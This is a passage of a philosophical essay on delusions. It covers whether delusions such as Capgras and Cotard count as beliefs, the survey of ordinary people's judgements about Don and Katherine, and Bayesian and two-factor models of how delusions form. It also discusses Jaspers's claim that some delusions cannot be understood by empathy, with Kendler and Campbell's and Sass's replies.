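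The argument depends on taking patients at their word, which Bortolotti defends in a later chapter with two examples. One is a man who, like Thornton's patient, said there was a nuclear reactor inside him. Bortolotti rejects the suggestion that the man was only describing a feeling, because he worried about the reactor and was frustrated when others didn't believe him. The other is a woman who said she was always pregnant and giving birth to a series of Messiahs. She felt privileged, and Bortolotti thinks she wouldn't have if she had merely wished to give birth to them.

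The woman's case is more convincing. A man with a frightening sensation of heat or energy inside him might also be worried, and people who report pain are often frustrated when nobody believes them. To tell whether he believed in an actual reactor, we would want to know if he did anything that only that belief would explain, such as warning his visitors about radiation.

Even if both patients believed what they said, a defender of Davidson can argue that they still had a rational background. Lavin and O'Brien write that people with monothematic delusions usually have otherwise unremarkable cognitive lives. DS had such a delusion, and Davidson accepted that a person can be very irrational about one subject.

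Patients with many delusions on different subjects are a better test, but they also raise a difficulty for Bortolotti's argument. When we say that a man moved house because he feared spies, we assume that he wanted to avoid them and thought moving would help. The explanation works because his action was sensible given his beliefs and desires. If he had bought a trombone instead, and could not say why, his belief about the spies would not have explained the purchase. So the better a delusion explains what a patient does, the more rationality of this kind we find in the patient.

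Bortolotti's examples therefore support the narrower conclusion that an interpreter can ascribe a belief, and use it to explain behaviour, even if the person holds it without good evidence and won't give it up. In 2011 she made the stronger claim that no interesting notion of rationality determines whether a state is a belief. Yet her own description of beliefs requires them to be meaningfully related to the person's other attitudes, sensitive to evidence and capable of leading to action. These requirements are modest, but they look like weak versions of the three standards of rationality that delusions fail to meet.

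### Ordinary irrational beliefs

Bortolotti also argues that critics of the doxastic view apply a double standard. They refuse to call delusions beliefs because delusions are irrational, but they don't say the same about other people's irrational beliefs. Healthy people are superstitious, reverse their preferences for arbitrary reasons and make mistakes about probability. They hold on to racial prejudices despite the evidence, and many do the same with inflated views of their own abilities. Scientists dismiss findings that count against their own theories more readily than findings that count against a rival's. Hypocrites fail to act on what they profess. If all these people have beliefs, irrationality alone cannot show that patients with delusions don't.

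Barrett and Wright reply that this does not show that delusions are beliefs. Delusions and many everyday beliefs are both irrational, but bats and birds both fly, and that does not make bats birds. Bortolotti's comparison removes one objection to the doxastic view, but she needs her evidence about endorsement and action to support the view itself.

Tumulty (2012) reverses the comparison and suggests that if delusions resemble certain irrational states of healthy people, perhaps neither are beliefs. Wilkinson is willing to accept something similar. He thinks belief is too important a concept for philosophers to be bound by everyday usage, and would say that a boss who professes equality between the sexes but hires only men does not really believe in it. This is plausible for the boss, whose conduct clearly conflicts with what he says, but much less plausible for a man who is sure, on poor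 evidence, that he is a better driver than most people and overtakes other cars as if he were.

Schwitzgebel's account lets us say that the boss and some patients partly believe what they say. Bortolotti worries that this is impractical, because people use judgements about belief to decide whether a patient is responsible for an act or can make decisions about treatment, and these questions usually need a yes or a no. But a fairground can set a minimum height for a ride without supposing that everyone above it is tall. Similarly, a court can decide whether a defendant was responsible by looking at what he understood and could control, even if there is no exact answer about whether he believed his delusion.

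### What people say about Don and Katherine

Many philosophers assumed that ordinary people would not ascribe a belief to someone who did not act on it. *Behavioral Circumscription and the Folk Psychology of Belief* (Rose, Machery and colleagues, 2017) tested this assumption with a story that closely follows the case of DS. Don and Katherine have been married for ten years when Don injures his brain in a car crash. Like DS, he recovers well, but he tells his friends, family and doctors that an impostor has replaced his wife.

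Each participant read one of two endings, chosen at random. In one, Don refuses to eat with Katherine, go to the cinema with her or sleep in the same bed. In the other, he continues to live with her and do all three. After answering a comprehension question, participants chose between "Don believes that Katherine is an imposter" and "Don does not believe that Katherine is an imposter".

The researchers collected answers from 5,788 people in 26 samples across 22 countries, using 17 languages. Most samples came from industrialised societies, but two came from the Bedouin in Israel and the Nasa people of Colombia. After they excluded 234 people who failed the comprehension question, 91% of participants ascribed the belief to Don when he avoided Katherine, and 80% still did so when he carried on living with her as before.

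The results varied somewhat by place. In Iran, participants were divided over whether the Don who carried on as before held the belief. In Guangzhou, China, just over half ascribed the belief to him, 34 percentage points fewer than ascribed it to the Don who avoided his wife. The gap in Mongolia was 27 points, though most participants there still ascribed the belief to him. Most of the other differences were small or absent.

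To explain this, Rose and colleagues propose that people first consider what someone sincerely says and, if that settles the matter, disregard what the person does. They consider behaviour only when the person has said nothing or may not be sincere. Rose and colleagues think this may be a universal principle, though they accept that a minority of people may not follow it. If everyone followed it, the two endings should have produced the same result, but they differed by 11 points.

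Mrs T sincerely said that McKinley was assassinated, but nearly everyone Stich asked denied that she believed it. Stich asked people informally, so his result is not strictly comparable with that of the Don study, which he also worked on. Still, the two results suggest that people take sincere assertion as strong evidence of belief only when they assume that the speaker understands what he is saying. Readers had no reason to doubt that Don knew what an impostor was.

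The experiment is good evidence about the ordinary concept of belief. Four out of five participants ascribed a belief without matching behaviour, and anyone who says that people won't do this has to explain that result. The experiment is weaker evidence about the alternatives to the doxastic view, because participants had only two options. They couldn't answer that Don half believed his delusion, or believed it only when he was talking about it. Participants also all read about the same kind of delusion, so we don't know whether people would say the same about Cotard delusion.

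A survey also can't establish what state Don is in. If a doctor tells Katherine that her husband believes she is an impostor, she will understand the doctor. But she will still need to ask whether her husband is likely to hurt her, and she can't learn that from how many people would use the word "believes".

### Whether a belief must be able to change

Wilkinson treats resistance to evidence as a way of believing badly, but many philosophers think that a state which could never respond to evidence would not be a belief. Helton defends a version of this idea in *The Revisability View of Belief*. She argues that to believe something, a person must be able to rationally revise the belief in response to any sufficiently strong evidence against it that is available to them. They need not actually revise it, and the belief need not have been based on evidence in the first place.

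She argues that beliefs are rationally required to change when strong evidence conflicts with them, and that nothing can be rationally required to change if it can't. It follows that every belief can change. A critic might accept the first premise but reject the second, and argue that a man who can never give up a prejudice still ought to, and that his inability is part of what is wrong with him.

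Helton compares the capacity to revise a belief to the fragility of a glass. A glass wrapped in thick padding won't break when someone hits it, but it is still fragile. Strong emotion or inattention can similarly stop someone from revising a belief they are capable of revising. She does not claim that being revisable is enough to make something a belief, since a belief may also have to guide action or contribute to reasoning.

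Flores applies the idea to delusions and argues that all or nearly all of them respond to evidence in this sense. One of her best examples is LU, who believed she was dead. A clinician asked LU whether she had ever seen a dead person, and how she had known the person was dead. LU said that her grandmother's eyes had been closed and that her grandmother had not moved. LU admitted that her own moving and talking did not fit this, and became less certain that she was dead. Within a week the delusion seemed to have gone. It might have passed anyway, but her doubts came in response to the questions, while she still had the delusion.

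Another patient, who had Capgras delusion, gradually worked out that the woman with him had been his wife Mary all along. He noticed that she could talk about things from 40 years earlier, and wondered how else she could know about them.

Flores finds signs of the same capacity in patients who keep their delusions. JK, a woman with Cotard delusion, agreed that she could feel her heart beating and concluded that such feelings were no evidence of being alive. She accepted that other people would not feel their hearts beat if they were dead, but said her own case was unique. Her reasoning was bad, but she was trying to fit the evidence to her claim rather than ignoring it. The writer Esmé Weijun Wang, who has also had Cotard delusion, recalls avoiding evidence that she was alive because it pointed to her insanity. Flores notes that someone whom evidence could not affect would have little reason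 to avoid it.

Cognitive behavioural therapy provides evidence from larger groups. Therapists encourage patients to examine the evidence for their delusions and consider other explanations, and reviews of trials have found that this can make patients less convinced of their delusions. Flores acknowledges that most of the effects are small to medium and the therapy doesn't work for many patients. She attributes these failures to masks such as recurring strange experiences, a wish to keep the delusion, and biases in reasoning. For example, when people with schizophrenia encounter evidence against their strongly held beliefs on all sorts of subjects, they adjust those beliefs less than other people do.

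It is harder to show that patients who never improve also have the capacity to respond to evidence. Flores argues that people whose delusions end can clearly respond to evidence afterwards, and that they are unlikely to have lost the capacity and then regained it. But illness can remove a capacity for a while, as a broken leg removes the ability to walk. It is also unclear whether DS's brain injury masks his capacity or removes it. If the injury is like padding around a glass, which leaves the glass fragile, he still has the capacity to revise his belief. If it is like a change to the glass itself, he might not, and on Helton's view his delusion would then not be a belief. Wilkinson could still call it a belief, provided DS was disposed to act on it.

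DS did briefly change his mind when his father claimed to have sent the impostor to China. But the story was false, and DS could accept it without giving up the idea that there had been an impostor. A better test would have been to telephone his father while DS was watching him, so that DS could hear the voice he trusted coming from the man he thought was an impostor.

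## How unusual experience can make a delusion intelligible

Even if DS meant and believed what he said, a listener may still wonder how anyone could come to think it. Brendan Maher's answer, as McKay explains in *Delusional Inference*, was that a delusion comes from normal reasoning about an intense and unusual experience. A valid argument from a false premise can have a false conclusion, so a wildly false belief doesn't prove that the person reasoned badly.

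Some people with brain injuries forget how mirrors work and treat them as windows. A man in this condition looks into his bathroom mirror and sees someone who seems to be on the far side of the wall. He knows that he is on the near side, so he concludes that the person isn't him. Anyone looking through a real window would reason the same way. His conclusion sounds baffling on its own, but it is easy to follow once we know that he takes the mirror for a window.

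John Campbell, by contrast, thought that the belief comes first and alters the experience. Psychologists could still use Capgras delusion to test part of Maher's idea, because they expected patients to lack a bodily response to faces and could measure that response.

### The missing response to familiar faces

People with prosopagnosia can't recognise familiar faces, though they can still recognise voices. In the 1980s the neuropsychologist R. M. Bauer found that some of them nevertheless respond physically to the faces of people they used to know. He proposed that the brain has two routes for recognising a face. One leads to conscious knowledge of whose face it is, and the other produces the emotional response that makes it feel familiar. In prosopagnosia, damage to the first route can leave the second intact.

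In 1990 the psychologists Hadyn Ellis and Andrew Young suggested that a patient with Capgras delusion recognizes a face but doesn't have the usual emotional response to it. He may make sense of the conflict by deciding that the person is an impostor. Hirstein and Ramachandran add that this could explain why the delusion usually concerns close relatives. A patient wouldn't expect to feel warmth on seeing the postman, so he would have no missing feeling to explain.

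Ellis and Young predicted that Capgras patients would not show the normal difference in skin conductance between familiar and unfamiliar faces. Researchers measure skin conductance by applying a small voltage across two fingers. Arousal makes sweat rise in the skin's ducts, even when none is visible, and the skin then conducts electricity better. Conductance normally peaks between one and five seconds after a face appears, and the peak is larger for a familiar face than for a stranger's.

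In *Reduced autonomic responses to faces in Capgras delusion*, Ellis, Young and colleagues (1997) tested five people with the delusion, five other psychiatric patients and five middle-aged members of the public. According to Ellis and Lewis (2001), both comparison groups responded more strongly to familiar faces than to unfamiliar ones, but the Capgras patients did not. When the researchers repeatedly played a loud tone, the Capgras patients responded much as the members of the public did, so they had not stopped responding to everything.

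Hirstein and Ramachandran ran a similar test on DS. In three sessions over six weeks, they showed him photographs of his parents, his grandfather, himself and celebrities such as Bill Clinton, mixed with photographs of strangers. Each photograph appeared for two seconds. Five of the six students they compared him with responded significantly more to familiar faces, but DS did not in any session.

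The results for DS are more mixed than this summary suggests. In the first session, his average response to familiar faces was four times his average response to strangers, but with only fifteen photographs the difference could easily have been due to chance. The second session had only three familiar faces. The third is the most convincing, because he responded more to strangers than to familiar faces on average. Together the two studies tested six patients, which is enough to take Ellis and Young's prediction seriously but not to show that every Capgras patient lacks a stronger response to familiar faces.

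Skin conductance also doesn't measure what a person feels. *Cognitive neuropsychiatric analysis of an additional large Capgras delusion case series* reports 13 patients' reasons for their belief, and only two mentioned a sense of unfamiliarity. The two-route model can't explain delusions about people who were never familiar. In seven of the 34 cases in that series, the supposed impostors included people other than relatives and partners. They were usually friends, neighbours or health workers, some of whom the patient may have known well, but one patient thought the population of Great Britain had been replaced.

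DS did something similar in another of Hirstein and Ramachandran's experiments, when he said that a series of photographs of one model showed three different women. He didn't know the model, so he can't have been missing a warmth that he used to feel for her. Hirstein and Ramachandran suggest that, without the normal emotional response, his brain failed to link successive memories of the same face. This is close to Wilkinson's idea that Capgras patients fail to merge two mental files.

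### Seeing an impostor or inferring one

Suppose a husband with Capgras delusion does have a strange experience when he looks at his wife. This experience could lead to his belief in two ways, which Pacherie (2008), in *Perception, emotions and delusions*, calls endorsement and explanation.

On the endorsement account, the woman looks to him like an impostor, and he believes what he sees, just as most people who see a tree believe that there is a tree. The step from experience to belief is therefore short, but the experience itself is hard to understand. Someone might look unfamiliar despite her familiar features, but an impostor is pretending to be someone else, and it isn't obvious that anyone could see that in a face.

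On the explanation account, his experience contains much less. He sees his wife's face, doesn't feel the usual warmth, and infers that the woman is someone else. We can easily understand how he could have this experience, but not why he chose such a bad explanation for it. Better ones are available, and his family and doctors may be urging him to accept them. People also tend to hold explanations tentatively, but he holds this one with complete conviction.

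Both accounts have to explain why he keeps the belief. Even if the woman looks like an impostor to him, he could decide that she only looks like one. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length appear unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and people who have measured the lines stop believing what they see.

The accounts may each be right about different parts of one delusion. Ellis and Lewis describe Alan Davies, a British teacher who came to believe after a car crash that his wife Christine had died in it and that the woman living with him was an impostor. Perhaps the woman looked like a stranger to him. But he can't have seen in her face that Christine had died, so he must have come to believe that some other way, most likely by trying to explain where his real wife was. Similarly, DS was plainly trying to explain the impostor's presence when he suggested that his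 father had hired the man to look after him.

In 2010 Max Coltheart, Peter Menzies and John Sutton proposed a version of the explanation account in which the patient has no strange conscious experience. In a passage that Young (2014) quotes in *Amending the revisionist model of the Capgras delusion*, they say that the first relevant thing the patient is aware of is the belief "That isn't my wife". By then, on their account, his brain has already registered the missing response and inferred a cause. This would explain why so few patients mention unfamiliarity. But it also means that the patient could not give the missing response as a reason, so a clinician who learned about it would understand what caused the belief but not how the patient would defend it.

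Garry Young (not Andrew Young) objects that this leaves out the patient's experience. He proposes that the thought of an impostor and a feeling of estrangement enter consciousness together. The feeling makes the thought more credible, and the thought makes the woman look more like an impostor. If Garry Young is right, the patient can point to an experience that seems to support the thought, but the thought itself produced part of that experience.

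### Calculating the probability of an impostor

Coltheart, Menzies and Sutton argued that the inference to an impostor could be perfectly rational. To make the case, they used Bayes' theorem, which gives the probability someone should assign to a hypothesis after receiving new evidence. McKay sets out their calculation for a man who has a small stroke on his way home. When he sees his wife that evening, his brain recognises her face but doesn't produce the usual response. The two hypotheses are that the woman is his wife and that she is a stranger who looks like his wife and claims to be her.

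The calculation needs two kinds of number. The prior is how probable each hypothesis was before he saw her. The likelihood is how probable the missing response would be if that hypothesis were true. Coltheart, Menzies and Sutton chose these figures to illustrate their point:

- The prior is 0.01 for a stranger and 0.99 for his wife.
- The likelihood of the missing response is 0.999 if she is a stranger and 0.001 if she is his wife.

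We multiply each prior by its likelihood. For the stranger this gives 0.01 × 0.999 = 0.00999, and for the wife it gives 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00099. The probability that the woman is a stranger is therefore 0.00999 ÷ (0.00999 + 0.00099), or about 0.91. So the husband, who started out 99% sure that he would find his wife at home, should now be about 91% sure that the woman is a stranger.

McKay objects that a prior of 0.01 is astonishingly high. A man who sees his wife once a day and assumes a 1% chance each time that she is an impostor would expect an impostor more than three times a year. McKay tries a prior of 0.00027, or about one impostor every ten years, which is still far too high for most marriages. Multiplying the priors by the likelihoods now gives 0.00027 × 0.999 ≈ 0.00027 for a stranger and 0.99973 × 0.001 ≈ 0.001 for his wife. The probability that the woman is a stranger is about 0.21,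 so he should believe she is his wife.

With these likelihoods, the two hypotheses end up equally probable when the prior for a stranger is exactly one in a thousand. The table keeps the likelihood for a stranger at 0.999 and varies the other figures. The first two rows come from the published calculations, and the other three apply the same formula to new numbers.

| | Prior for a stranger | Likelihood of the missing response if she is his wife | Resulting probability of a stranger |
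|---|---|---|---|
| Coltheart, Menzies and Sutton's figures | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.91 |
| McKay's lower prior | 0.00027 | 0.001 | 0.21 |
| A prior of one in a million | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| The lower prior, with a response that almost never fails | 0.00027 | 0.000001 | 0.996 |
| The original prior, with a response that often fails | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

The last row matters for someone like DS. A man who knows he has recently been in a coma has good reason to think that his reactions might be abnormal, even towards his real father. The missing response is then much less surprising on the ordinary hypothesis, and the probability of an impostor falls to 9%, even with the generous prior. Maher's view is therefore most plausible for a patient who has no idea that anything has happened to his brain.

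### McKay's alternative

Coltheart, Menzies and Sutton knew that a rational first guess would not explain why Capgras patients keep the delusion. A patient's friends tell him that the woman is his wife, her ring has the right initials in it, and she knows things that only his wife could know. Coltheart and his colleagues proposed that these patients have a second impairment, which prevents them from using new evidence to revise their beliefs.

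McKay points out that the patient would have to suffer the first impairment, form the delusional belief, and then suffer the second impairment before anyone could talk him out of it. If the second came first, or both came together, he couldn't use the missing response to revise his belief that the woman was his wife, and the delusion would never start. A general inability to revise beliefs should also stop him from noticing a change in the weather, and McKay knows of no evidence that deluded patients are that rigid.

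McKay proposes that the second impairment is a bias towards explanatory adequacy, which leads people to give too much weight to how well a hypothesis explains the evidence and too little to how improbable it was beforehand. He models the bias by moving each prior part of the way towards an equal split between the hypotheses. With two hypotheses and a bias of 2%, the prior for a stranger rises from 0.00027 to 0.00027 + 0.02 × (0.5 − 0.00027), which is about 0.01, and the prior for the wife falls to about 0.99. Coltheart, Menzies and Sutton started with almost the same priors, so the posterior probability of a stranger is again 0.91. The husband still believes that the woman is an impostor, but this time he has reasoned badly. The order in which the two impairments arose doesn't matter.

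A bias of 2% makes the impostor nearly 40 times more probable before the husband has seen any evidence. It would raise less plausible hypotheses even more. One with a prior of one in a million would also rise to about one in a hundred, so a man with this bias who couldn't find his keys might seriously consider that a ghost had taken them. McKay's account therefore has a version of the problem he found in the earlier one, since a general bias should produce strange beliefs on many subjects. In the series of 34 cases, 25 patients did have other delusions, which casts doubt on the usual description of Capgras as monothematic, at least among people whom psychiatric services treat. But nine had no other recorded delusion, and the bias alone doesn't explain why theirs stayed on one subject.

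Some independent evidence suggests that people with delusions weigh evidence unusually. In a 1988 experiment that McKay describes, researchers drew beads from one of two hidden jars. One held 85 red beads and 15 yellow, and the other held the reverse. Participants could ask to see up to 20 beads before deciding which jar they came from. Those with delusions asked for fewer beads than other participants did, and nearly half decided after seeing just one.

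Choosing a jar after one bead isn't clearly a mistake. If both jars are equally likely at the start, one red bead makes it 85% probable that the beads come from the mostly red jar. The task also can't show whether people neglect priors, because equal priors make no difference to the answer. McKay suggests telling participants that one jar is much more likely than the other, and paying them for correct answers. His account predicts that people with delusions would then be too quick to choose the unlikely jar when the first bead matched it.

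### People who lack the response but have no delusion

The main argument for a second fault is that some people seem to have the first one without becoming deluded. In 1995 Daniel Tranel, Hanna Damasio and Antonio Damasio reported on patients with damage to the lower middle (ventromedial) part of the frontal lobes. Like people with Capgras delusion, these patients showed no difference in skin conductance between familiar and unfamiliar faces, but they didn't think anyone had been replaced.

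McKay reprints a list of similar cases for other delusions. Some people mistake mirrors for windows but don't believe their reflection is a stranger. People with pure autonomic failure lack the bodily responses that normally accompany emotion. This lack is one proposed source of the Cotard belief "I am dead", but these people know they are alive. Many people with a paralysed left arm never claim it belongs to someone else. If these unusual experiences were enough to produce the delusions, all of these people should have them.

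Two-factor theorists conclude that a delusion needs a fault in evaluating beliefs as well as an unusual experience or response. Hirstein and Ramachandran similarly suggested that a second injury in DS, perhaps in the right frontal lobe, had damaged a mechanism that normally rejects far-fetched explanations. The series of 34 cases showed no sign that damage was mainly on the right, but brain scans were available for only seven of those patients, so this is weak evidence against the suggestion.

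The argument assumes that the ventromedial patients have the same experience as Capgras patients, and they may not. Ellis and Lewis point out that the damage could lie between the feeling of familiarity and the sweat glands. These patients would then feel the usual warmth when they saw a relative, although their skin wouldn't respond. They would have nothing strange to explain, so they wouldn't need a healthy second faculty to protect them from delusion.

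Corlett (2019) objects to this evidence for a different reason. Four ventromedial patients whom two-factor theorists often cite also failed to respond to emotionally significant stimuli other than faces. Their injuries extended into the part of the right frontal lobe that the theory links with evaluating beliefs. If that damage impaired their evaluation of beliefs, they had both faults but no delusion. McKay answered that two-factor theorists had already dealt with the first point and that the second was overstated. Corlett accepted that this softened some of his criticisms, but wrote that he had not changed his view of the theory.

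Maher's defenders reject the argument for another reason. Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof (2024), in *Revisiting Maher's One-Factor Theory of Delusion, Again*, say that one-factor theorists never claimed that a strange experience is sufficient for a delusion. Two people can hear the same creak on the stairs at night, and only one may think of a burglar. Nobody would infer that this person had a brain injury, because healthy people differ in how readily they jump to such conclusions. Similarly, one person who stops feeling warmth towards his wife may suspect that she is an impostor, while another goes to the doctor.

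Nie (2025), in *One-Factor versus Two-Factor Theory of Delusion*, replies that the evidence favours two factors. Researchers have found that delusions are associated with poor working memory and with a tendency to discount evidence against a belief, either of which could be the second factor. Nie argues that one-factor theorists have no neuropsychological evidence for the unusually "profound" experience they rely on, and none that delusional patients explain their experiences in a normal way. He admits that these associations don't establish a cause, and that it is debatable whether anyone has found the right second factor.

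That admission leaves the dispute open. The associations count against the idea that patients reason exactly like everyone else, but healthy people also commonly discount contrary evidence. If patients merely do so more, two-factor theorists can call this a second fault and their opponents can call it normal variation, even if they agree on the facts about every patient. They would disagree about the facts if two-factor theorists predicted a particular impairment that all deluded patients have and undeluded people with the same experience lack. So far, these theorists have proposed several candidates but have not agreed on one.

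Nie and his opponents also disagree about what makes a belief intelligible. Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof think everyday irrational beliefs are easy to understand, and that delusions resemble them. Nie gives the example of a mother who insists her son is innocent although she knows the overwhelming evidence against him. He thinks we are used to such beliefs but don't understand them until we can say what has gone wrong. Both views seem partly right. We can see why she would want her son to be innocent, but wanting this is no evidence that he is, and it doesn't explain how she can look at the evidence and still believe he is innocent.

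### Explaining a belief without justifying it

The same is true of Capgras delusion. If a husband no longer has the normal response to his wife's face, we can see why he believes that she is an impostor and not, say, that she is a spy or that his house is on fire. This helps us understand him because it connects the content of his delusion with something that has happened to him. But a belief can be connected to an experience in this way and still be a very poor conclusion to draw from it.

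The Bayesian calculation can put the husband's belief at 0.1% or at 99.6%, depending on the numbers we choose. We could make nearly any belief look probable this way, provided that it would explain some piece of evidence and we gave it a high enough prior. A gambler who thinks that his lucky hat wins races would look rational if we assumed that he had always thought hats very likely to have this power. So being able to construct a rational route to a delusion is only weak evidence that the patient took it. We would have better evidence if we found out the patient's numbers separately, for instance by asking how often he thinks other people's wives are replaced. Since many patients find such stories absurd when they hear them about strangers, the answer would probably be "almost never".

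An interpreter also can't use the calculation to work out what the husband believes, because it starts from hypotheses that somebody has already put into words. The figures 0.91 and 0.21 are both probabilities that the woman is a stranger. An interpreter who used McKay's lower prior and followed the principle of humanity would wrongly conclude that the husband believes she is his wife.

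## Whether some delusions are beyond empathy

Most people can imagine feeling nothing when they see a familiar face, and can see how this might make someone like DS suspicious. Karl Jaspers thought that clinicians cannot follow some delusions in this way. In *General Psychopathology* (first edition 1913), he called these delusions un-understandable and left their explanation to biology. His claim was narrower than the claim that nobody knows what these patients are saying.

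### What Jaspers thought we cannot understand

Jaspers took from the philosopher Wilhelm Dilthey a distinction between two ways of knowing about people, explaining and understanding. Explaining means inferring that one kind of event causes another because the two regularly occur together. Understanding means seeing, for example, why a cheated man has become suspicious, which doesn't require studying many cheated men. Kendler and Campbell (2013), in *Expanding the domain of the understandable in psychiatric illness*, quote Jaspers's summary: "We understand an action from motives; we explain a movement causally by nerve stimulation."

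Jaspers also distinguished two kinds of understanding by empathy, as Gough (2023) describes in *Understanding understanding in psychiatry*. Static understanding means grasping what a state of mind is like, such as hearing a voice when nobody is there. Genetic understanding means grasping how one state arises from another, as a lover's jealousy arises from betrayal. "Genetic" refers to origins, not genes. Both differ from what Jaspers called rational understanding. *A critical perspective on second-order empathy in understanding psychopathology* (Rashed, 2015) describes this as following the connections between thoughts, and therefore following what a speaker says. Someone who follows a proof in a textbook understands it rationally without learning anything about the author's feelings.

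Jaspers then divided delusions by their origins. Delusion-like ideas arise understandably from something earlier in the patient's mental life, such as guilt, humiliation or a hallucination. Kendler and Campbell describe a young woman who began to hear voices after a nasty fight with her boyfriend. The voices commented on whatever she did, even in the bathroom, and told her to scrub the potatoes more carefully. She wondered how the speakers could see her, remembered that an electrician had been in the flat the week before, and concluded that he had installed hidden cameras. She searched the light fittings for them. Her belief seems a fairly sensible guess once we know about the voices, though it sounds bizarre without them.

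Delusions proper, or primary delusions, don't arise in this way. The patient suddenly experiences something as having a special meaning, and Jaspers thought that nothing in the patient's earlier moods, wishes or character leads up to it. Kendler and Campbell illustrate this with a patient of Eugen Bleuler's who thought that everybody in the street was there because of him and that newspaper advertisements referred to him. On Jaspers's view, a clinician can still know several things about a patient like this:

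| Way of knowing | What the clinician grasps | Possible for a delusion proper? |
|---|---|---|
| Rational understanding | What the patient claims and what follows from it | Yes |
| Static understanding | What the patient's experience is like | No |
| Genetic understanding | How the delusion arose from earlier states of mind | No |
| Causal explanation | What in the brain or body produced it | Yes, in principle |

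The first row is the important one for interpretation. In a 1912 essay, Jaspers distinguished subjective symptoms, which a clinician can reach only by empathy, from objective ones, which anyone can observe or work out by thinking. *The epistemic harms of empathy in phenomenological psychopathology* (Spencer and Broome, 2023) points out that his objective symptoms include the rational content of what patients say, such as their reports of delusions. *Understanding incomprehensibility* (Wendler and Fuchs, 2023) likewise says that he was concerned more with where delusions come from and how patients experience them than with their content. He listed impossible content as one of the marks of a delusion, so he assumed that clinicians could tell what the content was. His view therefore doesn't support the idea that a patient's words have lost their meaning.

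DS is harder to classify. Gough counts Capgras and Cotard delusions among those Jaspers would have left to biology to explain, because questioning a patient about his life would never reveal why he thinks his wife is an impostor. But if DS no longer felt warmth when he saw his father, his first suspicion came from an experience we can imagine. By Jaspers's test, that suspicion looks like a delusion-like idea, though DS's refusal to give it up is still hard to understand.

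### Misfiring signals and lost copies

Kendler and Campbell think Jaspers drew the boundary in the wrong place because he couldn't know what neuroscience would discover. (Campbell is the philosopher who compared delusions to framework propositions.) They propose "explanation-aided understanding", in which a scientific account of what has gone wrong in the brain helps a clinician empathise with the patient. They apply it to two symptoms that Jaspers thought nobody could understand.

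The first is the delusion of reference. Some of the brain cells that release the chemical dopamine fire when an animal meets something that matters to it, good or bad. The animal then pays attention and tries to find out what is going on. Kendler and Campbell imagine a patient, Mr X, whose cells fire at the wrong moment while he watches the news, so that the newsreader's words suddenly seem important. He looks for the reason, notices that the newsreader is looking straight at him, and decides that the broadcast may contain hidden messages for him.

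Their everyday analogue is a mistake at an airport. You are waiting for someone you love, think you see her in the distance and rush to embrace her, then realise that the woman is a stranger. For a moment, you felt a strong emotion about someone who had no special meaning for you.

They offer another analogue for what Jaspers called delusional atmosphere, a state in which everything seems to have a new and uncanny meaning that the patient can't identify. A film opens with a long, slow shot of a peaceful suburb. The violins become frantic, and you grip your seat and search the screen, sure that something bad is about to happen, but you don't know what or where.

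The second symptom is the made action, a movement that a patient experiences as someone else's doing. One patient said, "My fingers pick up the pen, but I don't control them." Kendler and Campbell use a model by the neuroscientists Sarah-Jayne Blakemore and Chris Frith, which has four steps:

1. When the brain sends a command to move an arm, it also sends a copy of the command to a monitoring system, along with a prediction of how the movement will feel.
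2. The monitoring system compares the actual movement with the copy.
3. If it finds a matching copy, the person experiences the movement as their own.
4. In schizophrenia, the copy sometimes fails to arrive. The patient has moved the arm voluntarily, but it feels as if someone else moved it.

You can rest your elbow on the arm of a chair and raise your forearm, then have a friend lift it for you in the same way. Your arm follows the same path both times, but only the first movement feels like yours.

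These analogues help, but each lacks something that makes the patient's experience strange. At the airport, you had a reason to look out for a particular person and corrected your mistake when you got closer, whereas Mr X had no reason to expect a message and becomes more convinced when he looks closer. The misfiring signal would explain why the broadcast seemed important to him, but not why he thought it was about him. Someone in a cinema can feel that every object on the screen is significant without thinking the director is trying to contact them.

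The arm-lifting exercise has a similar gap. When a friend lifts your arm, your muscles are relaxed and you can see who is doing it, whereas the patient's own muscles pick up the pen and nobody else is there. To imagine this, you would have to combine the effort of lifting your own arm with the passivity of having it lifted, and the exercise gives you only one at a time. An analogue is even harder to find for another symptom Jaspers described, in which a patient has a thought and is directly aware that somebody else is thinking it.

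Kendler and Campbell accept that their method can't help if there is nothing it is like to have the symptom, as may be true of the involuntary movements in Huntington's disease, or if the experience contains nothing that we recognise. They agree with the philosopher Thomas Nagel that a complete account of a bat's sonar wouldn't tell us what it is like to be a bat. But they think schizophrenia is different, because patients' experiences are made up of familiar elements.

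Patients disagree about how far this is true. Daniel Paul Schreber, a German judge who wrote a memoir of his psychosis, warned his readers that it dealt with matters that "lack all analogies in human experiences". In her own memoir, the American law professor Elyn Saks, who has schizophrenia, compares an episode of "disorganization" to a sandcastle sliding away in the surf. She adds that such an episode is much harder to describe than extreme fear, which most people know or can imagine. From this comparison we can learn that she felt she was losing her shape gradually and could not stop it, but not what it is like for a self to lose its shape.

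Jaspers had already allowed that analogies can help. *Uma psicopatologia da longitudinalidade* (Piedade Neto, 2026), a thesis on Jaspers, describes how his 1912 essay divides experiences into three groups: those common to everyone, those that are variations on experiences we have had, and those we can approach only through metaphor and analogy. Jaspers put schizophrenia in the last group. So he could have accepted the airport and the cinema as analogies and still denied that they amount to empathy.

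An analogue helps us understand the patient, rather than someone with a milder problem, only if the patient's experience really contains the element the analogue picks out. Kendler and Campbell say that their argument doesn't depend on the two theories being true, since they offer them as examples of what science may discover. That is reasonable for an argument about what is possible. But if salience signals turn out to have nothing to do with delusions of reference, a clinician who thinks of airports will have imagined an experience that Mr X never had. Even if the theory is true, a clinician who thinks "another misfiring of his salience system" may only be classifying Mr X correctly, as a mechanic might identify a faulty alarm.

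### The patient as a solipsist

In *The Paradoxes of Delusion* (1994), the psychologist Louis Sass argued that many people with schizophrenia live in something like the world that a solipsist describes, in which only one's own mind and experience are real. He drew on Ludwig Wittgenstein's philosophy rather than on neuroscience. Hardly anyone defends solipsism, but Wittgenstein tried to work out why it can seem compelling to someone who withdraws from practical life and attends to experience itself.

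This reading makes some puzzling beliefs less arbitrary. If everything seems to exist only as your experience, you are at the centre of everything that happens. It would be natural to feel, as Bleuler's patient did, that the people in the street are there because of you. Sass thought his reading could also explain double bookkeeping. A patient who feels that his delusion belongs to a private reality may see no reason to act on it in the world he shares with the nurses.

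The solipsist's position is also unstable, as Sass recognised. Anyone who argues for solipsism is talking to somebody, and anyone who acts relies on a world they did not make up. Sass found similar contradictions in delusions. A patient may feel that the whole world depends on his mind and still complain to his doctor that other people are persecuting him.

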